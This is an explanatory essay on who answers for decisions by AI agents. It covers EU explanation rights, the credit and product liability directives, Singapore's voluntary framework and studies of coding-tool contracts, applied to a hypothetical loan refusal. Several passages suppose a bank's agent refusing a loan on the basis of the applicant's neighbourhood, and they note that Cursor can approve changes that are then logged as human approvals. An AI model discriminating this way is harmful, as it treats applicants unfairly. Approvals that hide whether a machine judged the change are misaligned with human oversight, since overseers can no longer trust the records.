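In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit inadequate. The company that made the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". A court found this was not enough under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. A second court then had to decide what the company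 should disclose.

The second court appointed an expert, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) lists what the expert wanted the company to disclose: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's score, so that the customer could check the answer.

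The Court of Justice focused on whether she could understand and challenge the decision. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't follow it. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

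The words "actually applied" matter for AI agents because they cast doubt on any explanation that a model writes afterwards, unless someone has checked it. They also rule out what the German loan consultants did when they blamed inflation for refusals they did not understand. The suggestion about different data is similar to the bank's test of rerunning an application with another address. So the ruling requires a kind of understanding that a company can often get by experiment, without reading the model's internal computation.

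Dun & Bradstreet withheld information that it had or could have obtained. A bank whose agents rely on a language model, by contrast, may not know what procedure the agents applied in a particular case. The press release contains no exception for ignorance, and such an exception would give companies a reason not to investigate. But no court has yet used the ruling to decide how much a bank must find out about an agent.

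The right also has a gap that affects the loan officer, because it covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only if the employee merely rubber-stamps the recommendation. A bank with an attentive officer may therefore owe less explanation than one whose officer signs everything unread, although the attentive officer may know no more about how the agents reached their recommendation.

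The Court of Justice had already narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Mondaq describes the ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. A bank that buys scores and nearly always follows them can't avoid the rules by having a person sign off. It is less clear how the ruling applies when the same bank runs the agents and employs the officer.

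Borrowers have a more specific right under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which national laws had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower, the borrower can ask for a person to intervene, for a clear explanation of the assessment, and for a review of the decision. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that this right replaces Article 86 of the AI Act for loans, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If he is right, the postponement of the AI Act matters much less to a refused borrower.

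Górski also thinks technical explanations are often inadequate for the people who receive them. Software could correctly report that the bank would have approved an applicant's loan if they had been 50 instead of 55. The applicant can't change their age, though the explanation may help them argue that the bank discriminated against older people. Górski wants lenders to justify a refusal by legal and social standards as well as describe how the system reached it. This would help with the outdated income record, since the directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate financial information, and no description of the scoring could justify a refusal based on irrelevant or inaccurate information. A justification alone would be less useful in the neighbourhood case, where the bank could find respectable grounds for a refusal that the agent had based on the address.

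American law has a similar rule. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A refusal letter that cited "overall risk" would be too vague under either rule. The American requirements apply however complicated the lender's software is.

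### When a defect is hard to prove

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm that a defective product causes even if they were not negligent, and they can't exclude this liability in a contract.

The injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, which can be very difficult with software that few people understand. The directive makes this easier in stages.

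1. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the manufacturer complies, but technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its connection to the harm, was likely. The court then presumes it.
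4. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

Suppose software in an insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous dose, and the manufacturer's records don't show why. The patient could show that the pump had worked properly until an update, and that the dose was ten times the previous day's. If the court thought a defect likely, the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise. The system's opacity therefore counts against the manufacturer. The directive doesn't require anyone to understand the model, but a manufacturer that does will find it easier to defend itself.

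None of this would help the refused applicant, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss such as that from being refused a loan. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people with claims based on fault. It would have required disclosure of evidence and let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans depend on national law for these claims, and it may require the applicant to prove fault without such help.

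### Singapore's voluntary framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents. Farrag and Saber note in *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) that version 1.0 makes human accountability one of its four pillars and adapts human review to counter automation bias. The framework advises organisations to limit what agents can access, allocate responsibilities among the people involved, and require approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends testing and monitoring agents and training their users.

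The framework covers agents from planning to use and gives more attention to multi-step work than most of the laws above. It is voluntary. A bank in Singapore could use it to decide what the head of lending should control, but a refused loan applicant could not sue the bank for ignoring it.

### What the coding-tool contracts require

A company that buys an AI agent also accepts a contract. Two 2026 studies examined these contracts in software development, where agents already do much of the work. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* covered 14 policy documents for nine coding tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers independently read each document for terms on ownership, responsibility, data, and automated or delegated use, then discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

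AI companies' contracts usually give users the rights to whatever the tool produces and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. Under OpenAI's terms, for example, users "own the Output" and must evaluate its accuracy. Anthropic's consumer terms cover "Actions" such as operating software, but still leave the risk with the user and limit the company's total liability to the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. Some contracts offer more protection, such as OpenAI's promise to indemnify enterprise customers against certain claims about output, unless they ignored or disabled relevant safety features.

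Farrag and Saber asked whether anyone could tell if users had done the checks these contracts assign them. They collected 121 items, including 18 policy documents from seven providers and the instructions for four coding agents: GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They divided the work into nine events, from assigning a task to releasing the software, and recorded who could act at each, who had to check, who bore the consequences and what record remained. A second person reclassified most of the checking mechanisms without having seen the original labels. Agreement was 0.81 on whether a mechanism forces a check and 0.75 on who performs it, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

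They also found that the terms mostly make users responsible for "output" as a whole. Five of the nine events, including review and merging, never appear in the 18 policy documents. None of the tools' instructions describes a record showing that a user performed the required check. GitHub's log records that someone submitted a review, but the fields listed for that event don't include whether the reviewer approved the change or what they examined. GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days.

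Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions. The software can also assess a proposed change, approve it if the risk is below a limit the user has set, and record this as an ordinary approval. The user is still responsible under the contract, but someone reading the record later might not be able to tell whether a person or the software judged the change. Manji found the same problem in his own company's approvals.

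There are exceptions. Replit disclaims responsibility for accuracy but doesn't explicitly tell users to check. GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate output, but Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the large-customer terms they searched. GitHub's agent also cannot approve or merge its own changes. But for 13 of the 15 mechanisms that force a check, the customer can switch the mechanism on or off, or may have permission to bypass it.

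Both studies examined documents, so neither shows what users do or how a court would apply the terms. A missing clause doesn't prove that there is no duty, because the general law may impose one. Farrag and Saber also had to correct themselves, because later readers refuted five of their eight original claims that something was undocumented. Other readers confirmed the finding about missing records, but those errors are a reason to treat it with some caution.

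### The whole process or a role

The instruments differ in how much of a process they reach and in what they require people to know or keep.

| Instrument and place | How much it reaches | Understanding or records |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* (British Columbia) | Everything on the company's website | Neither, but the company must take reasonable care |
| Sanctions on lawyers (United States) | The filing that a lawyer signs | Understanding of the output, but not of the model |
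| AB 316 (California) | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Neither |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 (EU) | Separate duties for the provider and deployer | Both, but only a general understanding of the system |
| Rights to an explanation (EU) | The decision about one person | Understanding of how the decision came about |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | The product, including its software | Neither, but missing evidence counts against the manufacturer |
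| Agentic AI framework (Singapore) | The agent's whole life | Both, but voluntarily |
| Coding-tool terms (set by contract) | The customer's use of the output | Usually a check, with no record that it happened |

The rules that assign responsibility most broadly tend to require the least understanding of what went wrong. A court that holds a company responsible for its whole website or product can leave the company to find the cause, because the injured person receives the same compensation either way. Lawmakers require an explanation mainly where someone needs to contest a decision. This pattern matches the distinction between compensation and answerability. It also suggests that existing law supports whole-process responsibility more broadly than it supports the argument from opacity.

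Unlike most of the public rules, the contracts move responsibility towards the customer, with little regard for who could have prevented the harm. But they bind only the parties, so an applicant who never agreed to a model developer's terms does not lose any rights because of them.

### Who would answer for the loan refusal

In Vienna, the applicant could ask the bank for a human explanation under the law that implements the Consumer Credit Directive. If the officer had only rubber-stamped the refusal, the applicant could also use the GDPR. Either way, the applicant would learn which income figure the bank had used, and could have it corrected and ask for a review. The bank's clearest failure would be relying on inaccurate financial information, which the applicant could prove without a reasoning trace. If the agent had refused the loan because of the neighbourhood, the bank would have to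 investigate further before it could describe what the agent did.

In California, the applicant would be entitled to the principal reasons for the refusal. The bank could accurately reply "low income", since its agents considered that, and the applicant might then notice that the figure was old. If the applicant sued for discrimination over the neighbourhood, AB 316 would stop the bank and the model developer from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously, but they could still blame each other. In British Columbia, an applicant could rely on *Moffatt* if they had lost money by believing false information from one of the bank's agents, such as a statement that it would use their latest payslip. The ruling would be of little use against a refusal based only on a faulty record.

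The loan officer has few duties to the applicant under any of these instruments. Once the AI Act's postponed rules apply, the bank will owe the officer training, support and enough authority to oversee the system effectively. This allocates responsibility better than the lawyers' cases do, because the bank decides how many files the officer receives. But the Act doesn't prevent the bank from disciplining the officer afterwards, which would be a matter for employment law.

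The model developer is the hardest party for the applicant to hold responsible. In the EU, its reports on the model go mostly to regulators and to companies that build on it. Its contract with the bank, if it resembles the coding-tool terms, makes the bank responsible for checking the output. If the developer knew that its model tended to choose the longer of two documents and had not told the bank, the applicant would probably still complain to the bank. The bank would have to show that the developer's silence breached the contract or some other duty, and would need evidence about the model's general behaviour, most of which the developer holds.
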